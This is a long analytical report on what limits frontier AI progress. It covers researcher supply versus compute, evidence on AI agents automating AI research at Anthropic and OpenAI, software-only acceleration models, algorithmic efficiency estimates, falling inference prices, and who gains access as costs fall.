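American job advertisements suggest that companies value experience. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that technical roles at American frontier developers required an average of 5.5 years of experience. About 85% of those companies' openings were in San Francisco. This concentration helps knowledge move between companies there but may slow its spread elsewhere.

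### The case that compute runs short first

China's best models are only months behind American ones, even though Chinese developers ask for little experience when hiring and some employ only a few hundred people. In technical job postings, they asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, or 3.4 years among postings that stated a figure, and nearly a fifth of their engineering openings were for students and recent graduates. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company "hires on ability, not experience". Caixin puts Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, at about 300 people and MiniMax at just over 400.

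This is good evidence that capable young researchers can learn to build strong models quickly. It is weaker evidence that they could advance the frontier themselves, because followers can read published papers and train on the outputs of stronger models.

There are also enough qualified people for growth to continue until about 2030. Heninger expects shortages of particular skills but no hard limit on headcount before 2033. If his main trends continue, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would together employ about 400,000 people in July 2030. If 12% of them were researchers, the same share as in Anthropic's job postings, the three companies would need 48,000 researchers, a little over a fifth of the number of AI authors and inventors now in the United States. By July 2033 they would need more than 500,000 researchers, over twice the current US pool. Hiring on the recent trend would therefore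 become implausible in the early 2030s unless the pool grew very fast.

Payroll costs might slow hiring earlier. Anthropic's employees now cost an average of about $1.3 million each a year. At that rate, 160,000 employees would cost over $200 billion a year, two and a half times the company's annualised revenue in October 2026. The average would fall if most recruits were juniors or sales staff, but Anthropic would still need much more revenue to pay them.

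Compute becomes a constraint sooner on similar extrapolations. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep quadrupling their compute, they will need half of the world's capacity by early 2029, and customers will want many of those chips. If research compute only doubles each year as a result, while research staff grow faster, each researcher will have less compute for experiments. Headcount is also becoming a poorer measure of research labour, because AI agents at OpenAI were already doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*.

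### Evidence that would decide between them

If people were a tighter limit than compute, some companies would own chips they could not use well. xAI is one possible example. Its decision to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic suggests that it lacked the staff, ideas or customers to make better use of the site itself. But Anthropic wanted the chips, and rental prices were rising. The evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that compute limits the industry as a whole, though a shortage of people or customers may limit a single company.

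Comparing developers with similar amounts of compute would help as well. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs has about 84% as much compute as Anthropic. A lasting gap between their best models would suggest that people and methods matter more than another increase in chips. If Meta caught up soon after hiring its rivals' researchers, that would show that a few people make a large difference and that their knowledge spreads quickly once they move. Slow progress after such hiring would suggest that expertise belongs to whole teams and takes years to rebuild.

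Job vacancies could provide a more direct test of whether talent is scarce. Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings. If senior research and cluster-engineering roles stay open much longer than other jobs while their pay rises, the companies are probably short of qualified people. The test would be stronger if companies also published how long new researchers take to become fully productive, because the argument for a talent limit depends on that time being long.

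## Whether AI systems can replace scarce researchers

Frontier developers already give much of their research work to AI agents, and can run as many copies of them as their chips allow. Agents now do most of the coding and much of the work of running experiments. They also design experiments and interpret the results well when people have set the problem, but they are still weak at choosing which problems are worth the computing power.

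### Writing code and running experiments

Claude now writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, according to The Decoder. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Research output rises by less than that, because coding is only part of the job. If output rose with the square root of the amount of code, for example, eight times as much code would mean 2.8 times as much research. Kwa (2026) of METR found that several standard economic models all implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which may not be true of code that agents write. Some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

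People also have to check the code. The Decoder reports that human review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law, under which the steps that do not get faster limit the whole process. If a tenth of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes ten times as fast, the whole job goes only 5.3 times as fast.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, nearly six for every employee. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents doubles about every month. At that rate, spending would rise 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend must slow soon. Spending also doesn't measure what the agents achieve.

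### Designing experiments and interpreting them

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research judgment separately from coding skill. The researchers gave 20 models eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI research. The model under test planned experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time. They also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best expert attempt.

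One measure of research judgment is how much compute it saves. A researcher who reaches the same score as an expert with half the experimental compute has twice the expert's "experimental taste". Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first, with 2.3 times the taste of the best expert attempts at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The 95% interval for that ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so its true lead could be small. The leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

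Newer models need far fewer experiments to reach a given result, but their final scores still double only every 14.6 months, no faster than the old trend predicted. The experiments were also tiny. At the $1.40 an hour that Patel gives for a Hopper chip, 40 hours cost $56. The test therefore cannot show whether the same judgment holds for experiments that use thousands of chips.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a similar test that Anthropic ran on real research sessions. At difficult points, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

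### Choosing what to study

Models do worse when they have to choose the research question. In TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic, models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree on 77%. With so few pairs, random error alone is about five percentage points, so the model's advantage over guessing is somewhat uncertain.

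*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with human-written papers in four research areas. The agents usually identified a field's broad directions but were much worse than human researchers at turning them into concrete approaches. Both tests score models on how well they agree with people, so a model with better judgment than people would also lose marks. That seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since METR's staff found no use for the AI evaluations that models designed for them.

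### Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's research and development AI performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, "collaborates", AI performs large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic graded its work from Slack messages and other internal records, using ratings from its own models. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and over 90% was at AL3 or above. No measured area had reached AL5.

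Leading a task in this sense does not include deciding that the task is worth doing. The estimate also does not measure how much the work matters. If researchers give agents many small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, AI's share rises even if people still do everything that determines the quality of the next model. Outsiders cannot check whether this is happening because the records are private.

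Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data are a weak basis for that forecast. The remaining tasks are probably the hardest for agents, and likely include choosing research questions.

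### METR's assessment

METR's study of Anthropic is more direct, because it measures how fast the models improve. For 11 weeks, METR's staff examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, records of compute and staffing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

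The result depends on the models and methods used. Different analyses of the benchmarks give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. METR's is higher because it also counts newer models that Anthropic has not released (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

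METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though it says other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One such factor may be the shift to reasoning models, which Epoch AI found were improving two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline period starts six months before the first reasoning models came out, so slow early growth may make the later pace look more exceptional. METR warns that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually low, and that the index favours tasks with checkable answers. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates rose further near the end of the study.

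METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely because progress depends so much on training compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year, effective compute grew 15-fold a year. If the index follows the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its pace requires 225-fold growth a year. With compute still supplying only a factor of five, efficiency would have to improve 45-fold a year, which is about 3.5 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. Either Anthropic's methods have improved at an astonishing rate, or its efficiency gains were already well above threefold, or the index exaggerates the change. Most of the evidence that might settle this is in the part that Anthropic redacted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic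 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. Those who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR treats these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In spring 2026, when staff reported a fourfold gain, Ryan Greenblatt guessed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that research labour had actually sped up about 1.55-fold.

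Controlled experiments could test such reports, but they have become harder to run. In an early METR study, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%. METR then recruited 57 developers for a second study, but in February METR (2026) reported that selection effects had undermined it. The developers and tasks missing from the experiment may be the ones AI helps most, so the second study may understate the benefit.

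### Whether more research labour helps without more compute

Even perfect AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. The central dispute is about how much research output rises if labour becomes abundant while compute stays scarce. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a cost-minimising company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, the company needs the inputs in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. Below 1, the scarcer input increasingly limits output. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. With equal weights for labour and compute,

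research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity

At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of labour × compute. The table shows how many times research output rises when labour grows and compute does not:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
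| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

The elasticity makes only a modest difference at first. Results range from 1.8 to 4.3 for a tenfold increase in labour, and from 2 to 30 for a hundredfold increase. Today's evidence comes from moderate increases, so it is hard to tell from it what would happen with millions of AI researchers.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily substitute one for the other should buy much more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of about 2.6 when they measured compute in the ordinary way. The estimate fell to about zero when they instead measured it by how many experiments near the size of a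 frontier model a company could run. If compute stayed fixed and the two inputs had equal weights, a tenfold increase in labour would multiply research output by 4.6 on the first estimate and leave it unchanged on the second.

The results differ because frontier models kept growing, so a near-frontier experiment got more expensive even as a fixed amount of computation got cheaper. The first count is right if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, and the second is right if they have to test ideas close to full scale. The data are too limited to show which is right, because they cover only four companies, rely partly on guesses about private spending, and end before AI agents did much research.

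### Whether small experiments predict large ones

Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most valuable improvements show their benefits only at large scale. He and his colleagues reviewed the methods behind several families of language models, then tested some of them on a model with 165 million parameters, measuring how much more compute it would need to do equally well without each method. Three methods that help at any size, LayerNorm, RoPE and FlashAttention, together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, gave no benefit in training at that size but became important in much larger models. He estimates that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts compute by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, and that methods that depend on scale in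 this way account for perhaps 99% of the gains so far.

If he is right, a developer with many AI researchers and few chips would find the small improvements and miss the large ones. But the experiment supports this only weakly. It used one small model, so it could not measure how any benefit changes with model size, and the classification relied partly on which methods appeared in published large models. It also left out reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress.

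Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He points out that as frontier runs grew, developers could run fewer experiments at that scale, yet algorithmic progress did not slow, as it should have if such experiments were essential. The transformer's history supports his objection, because the largest model in the 2017 paper that introduced the architecture was trained on eight chips in three and a half days. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many effects of scale.

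That reply weakens his own conclusion for the companies that matter most. One per cent of Anthropic's estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents, running for a month at 40% of rated speed, would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than half of what GPT-4 took to train. Anthropic could therefore run dozens of GPT-4-scale experiments a year with its existing chips. Whether those experiments are large enough depends on how far current frontier models exceed that scale. Developers with much less compute would face the problem sooner.

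### How much of Anthropic's speed-up came from experiment compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but developers also use chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to double its R&D compute too. Software progress then doubles, with labour contributing 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute 45%. Applying this split to METR's figures reduces the share due to AI labour from 80% to 44%, with the other 36% due to R&D compute.

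His argument shows only what Anthropic had reason to do, but the company's accounts give him some support. Its compute bill nearly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, a yearly rate of more than eightfold, compared with about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025. Higher rental prices and more customers explain part of the increase. But compute was also scarce, and if Anthropic could not get as many chips for experiments as it wanted, more of the credit belongs to labour.

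The extra chips could still count as AI's contribution, since better agents made them worth buying, but a developer that could not get more chips would gain less. Under this formula, doubling labour alone raises software progress only 1.46-fold, and repeating the 3.5-fold rise in the pace of efficiency gains would take nearly ten times the labour. METR did not expect a shortage of compute for experiments to hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, although its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

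### Acceleration through software alone

Some researchers think that AI could keep speeding up its own development even if the stock of chips stopped growing, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, and more capable ones, which would then improve the software again. A related idea is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this is possible but not inevitable, and that it has not happened yet.

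Agents would have to do nearly the whole research cycle, or the remaining human work would set the pace. The gains from each improvement would also have to outrun the growing difficulty of finding the next one. With fixed chips, doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, which on Greenblatt's formula raises research output by 0.55 doublings. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research output. Then the next doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last only if

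0.55 × *r* > 1, or *r* > 1.8

Past growth gives a rough estimate of *r*. If a developer's research staff doubled each year and its R&D compute quadrupled, its research output grew by 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45 doublings a year. If efficiency tripled each year, which is 1.58 doublings, *r* was about 1.58 / 1.45 = 1.1. Acceleration would then fade, with each doubling of efficiency taking about 29% longer than the one before. But if efficiency grew tenfold a year, *r* was about 2.3, and each doubling would take about 8% less time than the one before. The break-even point is a little over sixfold growth a year, and researchers have not measured efficiency growth well enough to tell whether it is above or below that.

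This calculation leaves out at least two important effects. Better software produces more capable researchers as well as more of them, and TasteVal suggests that more capable researchers can get the same result with less compute. Both effects would make a self-sustaining acceleration easier. But the formula also assumes an elasticity of 1. If the true value is lower, compute becomes a tighter limit as AI labour grows, and the acceleration must eventually stop unless software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

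The evidence from 2026 makes this scenario more plausible than it looked a year earlier. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Greenblatt describes that threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress.

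However, all of this happened while Anthropic was buying chips and hiring people faster than almost any other company, so its compute was not fixed. Its researchers also used Claude mainly as an assistant. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A doubled pace could also reflect a one-time gain from capable coding agents, after which progress would stay at the new rate.

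AI can already relieve a shortage of programmers and research engineers, and probably part of the shortage of people who can design experiments. It has not yet replaced the few people who decide what a frontier developer should try next. By March 2028, OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning. If it succeeds, compute for testing ideas will matter more than the number of people who can come up with them.

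## How efficiency gains lower the cost of a given capability

Once a frontier model can do something, a model that does it equally well gets cheaper to build and run every year. Better training algorithms and data lower the cost of building it, and better chips lower the cost of both building and running it. Running costs also fall when developers find more efficient inference methods or distil large models into smaller ones.

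### How the savings work

Filtering the data can make training much cheaper. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, 2026) compares public datasets from different years. OpenWebText, from 2019, contained about 9 billion tokens, all from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The makers of newer datasets such as UltraFineWeb start from copies of the whole web. They train a classifier, a simple model that sorts text, to predict which pages will improve a language model, and keep the pages with high scores. A model trained on those pages needs less compute to reach a given test score because less of its training data is spam and repetitive filler.

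Chips do more work per dollar partly by using shorter numbers. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 35 at 4 bits, so a chip can read it from memory in a quarter of the time. Chips with circuits for 4-bit arithmetic can also do more operations a second. Because developers also have to adapt their models so that rounding does little harm, the gain is easy to count twice, once as better hardware and once as better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026 whose author claims no expertise in training language models, suggests that Dario Amodei's guess that efficiency improves about fourfold a year may include such double counting.

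Some inference methods save money by shrinking the KV cache, the stored results from earlier in a conversation. A standard language model compares each new token with earlier ones using dozens of parallel attention heads, and each head has its own entries in the cache. Grouped-query attention, which Meta used in Llama 3, lets several heads share one set of entries. If 64 heads share eight sets, the cache shrinks to an eighth of its size, so the same rack can hold more long conversations at once.

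These savings multiply. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. The forum post suggests how the roughly 600-fold fall might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

The individual factors are guesses, but the total works out at about 2.5-fold a year, sustained for seven years.

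### How quickly training compute falls

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a formula to results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023. The formula relates each model's errors in predicting text to its size, training data and date.

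Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale, which made it possible to compare the compute behind equally capable models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew lines through the models that had reached each capability level with the least compute so far. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed these estimates and added a best guess of its own:

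| Estimate | Covers | Yearly fall in compute | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5- to 64-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2- to 50-fold |
| MIRI | all training, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2- to 200-fold |
| Epoch AI | all training | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold |

The ranges are so wide because developers rarely publish their training compute, which leaves few models to compare. A single pair can give an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth as much compute. If that happened every month, efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year. A different weakness of Ho and colleagues' formula is that it assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, without this assumption,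 the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

Newer estimates are probably higher partly because they include some gains from reinforcement learning. They may also include distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Researchers usually count the compute used to train the small model but not the larger one, so distillation looks like a big gain in efficiency.

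Experiments avoid some of these problems. Dwarkesh and Han took the best-known public training recipe and dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give. This rate is probably too low for the frontier, because the experiment left out generated data and reinforcement learning, and the models were too small to benefit from methods that matter mainly in large ones.

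Even so, the result suggests that better data accounts for much of the progress usually credited to algorithms. Most of the datasets were selected from the same copies of the web, so this kind of progress will eventually run out unless generated text can replace web text. Dwarkesh and Han also expect large models to gain less from strict filtering, because they have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

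### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some efficiency gains depend on how much compute a developer has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that most language models used before 2017. They trained both at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

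They also removed newer features from a modern transformer, including its methods for tracking word order and keeping numbers within a stable range. This made the model less efficient by about the same factor at every size tested. All the improvements they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, together raised efficiency 7.9-fold at small scale. Adding published estimates for sparse models, data and text encoding brought the total gain to about 76-fold.

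They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023:

352 (LSTM to early transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla scaling) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The first two gains grow with compute and account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is still below the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues take from Ho's work. Better data may explain part of the difference.

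The 2023 figure is a very long extrapolation from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and it depends on the same pattern holding across a further 100,000-fold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two designs' rates of improvement by 25% in either direction, and the scale-dependent gains still accounted for most of the total. This gives the estimate some support, but it does not test whether the pattern itself changes at large scale. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

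If the pattern does hold, the usual account of progress gives algorithms too much credit. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows 63% a year when training compute grows 4.1-fold, which implies

advantage over an LSTM ∝ training compute^0.35

This advantage can grow without any new discoveries. A modern sparse transformer has a constant advantage of about twofold over an ordinary transformer trained with the same compute, so algorithmic progress measured against the ordinary transformer is zero. The measured rate of progress depends on which old model researchers use for comparison.

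Slower compute growth would therefore reduce measured efficiency gains too. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the advantage over an LSTM would grow about 15% a year instead of 63%. Developers might also find fewer good ideas if, as Josephson argues, small experiments miss the most valuable ones. This weakens the case for acceleration through software alone. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year is above the break-even rate of a little over sixfold, but that calculation attributes gains to research that may have come from larger training runs.

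Small developers benefit less from scale-dependent methods. By the same formula, a developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute gets about an eleventh of the leader's gain from switching to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have become only 20 times as efficient over a decade, compared with the 32-fold gain in hardware efficiency that Moore's law would give. But an H100 can do that much computation in under a minute, so even a small company works at a much larger scale. Small developers can also download carefully filtered data, which seems to help small models most.

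### The price of a fixed test score

The price users pay to run models has fallen even faster than the cost of training them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The paper used five benchmarks in mathematics, science, chess and other puzzles. For each score, it identified the cheapest model that could reach it at each point in time, counting all the tokens the model used. A model with a low price per token can therefore be expensive by this measure if it needs a very long chain of reasoning.

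GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology, shows how large the falls can be. A model from OpenAI's o3 series, released in January 2025, could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. (The score is adjusted for guessing and equals 81.25% correct answers, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.) Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, or four hundredths of a cent. From the unrounded costs, that is a 725-fold fall:

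725^(12 ÷ 18) ≈ 81-fold a year

At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only 47-fold in that time, to about two-thirds of a cent. New capabilities get cheaper faster than old ones. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model first reaches a score, and 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until rivals catch up, but they did not test this.

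Other methods give different rates. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, an earlier study, found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, but it used prices per token, which don't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) included the number of tokens used and found that costs fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

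All of these prices are based on test scores, and developers can train models specifically to do well on tests. Few users switch to the cheapest adequate model every time one appears, so they save less than the figures suggest. For important work, users also have to pay people to check the results, and that cost may not fall when tokens get cheaper.

### Why prices fall faster than training compute

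Ho's rate describes the FLOP needed to train a model, and the 13-fold rate describes the dollars needed to use one. A gain in training efficiency carries over only partly. Under Chinchilla scaling, training compute grows with the square of a model's size, while the cost of producing a token is roughly proportional to its size. If a fixed capability needs a third as much training compute, the model can be about 1.7 times (√3) smaller. Chips also do 1.49 times as much computation per dollar each year:

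expected yearly fall in price = √3 × 1.49 ≈ 2.6

A factor of about five remains unexplained. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, the expected fall is 4.7-fold and the unexplained factor is a little under three.

Cheaper inference methods explain part of the fall in the price of a given capability, and distillation probably explains a large part. Developers can also train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla-optimal amount. This takes extra training compute but makes every answer cheaper, so the price of a capability can fall even as the compute used to train for it rises.

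Competition lowers prices without making anything more efficient. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate out its effect by looking at open-weight models, which many companies can offer and which therefore sell for close to the cost of running them. After subtracting the effect of better chips, they attributed about a threefold fall in price each year to better methods, including distillation. They found that closed models' prices fell faster and attributed the difference to shrinking profit margins. Those margins may have kept shrinking. In summer 2026, PYMNTS reported in *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks.

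### Why total spending keeps rising

Cheaper AI makes more uses worthwhile. Asking a model one question about each of a million documents would cost $300,000 at 30 cents a question and $400 at GPT-5.6 Luna's price. Hardly any business would pay $300,000 for a routine task, but many would pay $400.

Total spending rises if use grows faster than prices fall. Token use has been growing about tenfold a year, and Exponential View's estimate of industry revenue rose 4.2-fold in the year to October 2026. Revenue per token therefore fell only about 2.4-fold, even though the price of a fixed test score fell about 13-fold. The comparison is rough because many tokens are free to users, but it suggests that most customers moved to better models instead of buying last year's capability for less.

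Better models often use more computation on each answer. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running frontier models on its benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In one extreme case, o3 at a high setting cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held constant. AI agents use still more computation because they make many requests to complete one task. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the inference cost of an agent-based process could rise more than fivefold by 2028, despite efficiency gains.

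Developers also reinvest what they save in stronger models. A company whose methods become three times as efficient could train an equally good model for a third of the price, but rivals could soon offer one too. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that no company could keep a market advantage for long with a fixed level of capability, because models that run on a home computer were a year or less behind the frontier.

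Demand may not keep growing this fast. If prices fell 13-fold in a year and customers bought only five times as much, revenue would drop by more than 60%. Companies that have ordered data centres years in advance could be hurt more by a pause in demand growth than by one in efficiency gains.

### The cost of matching and the cost of leading

A follower's costs fall while the leader's rise. Suppose today's best model cost $1 billion to train. The cost of matching it later falls with better algorithms and better chips, while the cost of the leading run rises 3.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the recent trend:

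| Years from now | Matching today's model, efficiency up 3-fold a year | Matching today's model, efficiency up 10-fold a year | Training the new leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $224 million | $67 million | $3.5 billion |
| 2 | $50 million | $4.5 million | $12 billion |
| 3 | $11 million | $0.3 million | $43 billion |

After two years, the leader is spending about 245 times as much as the follower, even on the slower estimate. But at the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the follower's model is 28 points behind. The table covers only the final training run, and experiments, data and staff add a good deal to both developers' costs. A follower with little compute also may not get the full gain from methods that work best at large scale.

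The high estimates of training efficiency, such as MIRI's, describe the cost of catching up, not how quickly a leader with a fixed amount of compute could improve its own models. Followers can copy proven methods and train on a stronger model's outputs, but the leader has no stronger model to learn from. If companies stopped paying for larger training runs, followers would keep catching up for a while, but the fastest savings would probably end once they reached the frontier.

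## Who gains access as costs fall

As AI gets cheaper, some kinds of access spread faster than others. People can use a model on its developer's computers, run a copy of its weights (its trained parameters), modify that copy or train a new model. These need very different resources:

| Kind of access | What it takes | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Use | an account and money for tokens | control over prices, limits and when the model is withdrawn |
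| Run | downloadable weights and enough chips | the training data and code |
| Modify | the same, plus suitable data and a licence that allows it | changes to the original training |
| Train | chips for experiments and a final run, data, researchers | the leaders' unpublished methods |

Paying to use a model is the easiest form of access. A million tokens of output from Claude Fable 5.2 cost $40, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Running a leading open-weight model is much harder. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

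Modifying a small model can be cheaper than running a large one. A method called LoRA trains only a few added parameters, so a developer can adapt a model in hours on a single high-end chip, as AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains. Training a comparable model from scratch is harder. The nonprofit Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative requires of open-source AI.

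### Why leaders gain from the same savings

Cheaper training has two effects, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). More developers can afford a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. Training a model to correctly classify 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. But a fixed budget also buys more performance, which the paper calls the performance effect.

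Suppose a large company, a smaller one and an individual each keep their budgets constant. As training becomes more efficient, the large company is the first to train a model with some new capability. The smaller company can do the same later, and the individual later still, but by then the large company's models can do more.

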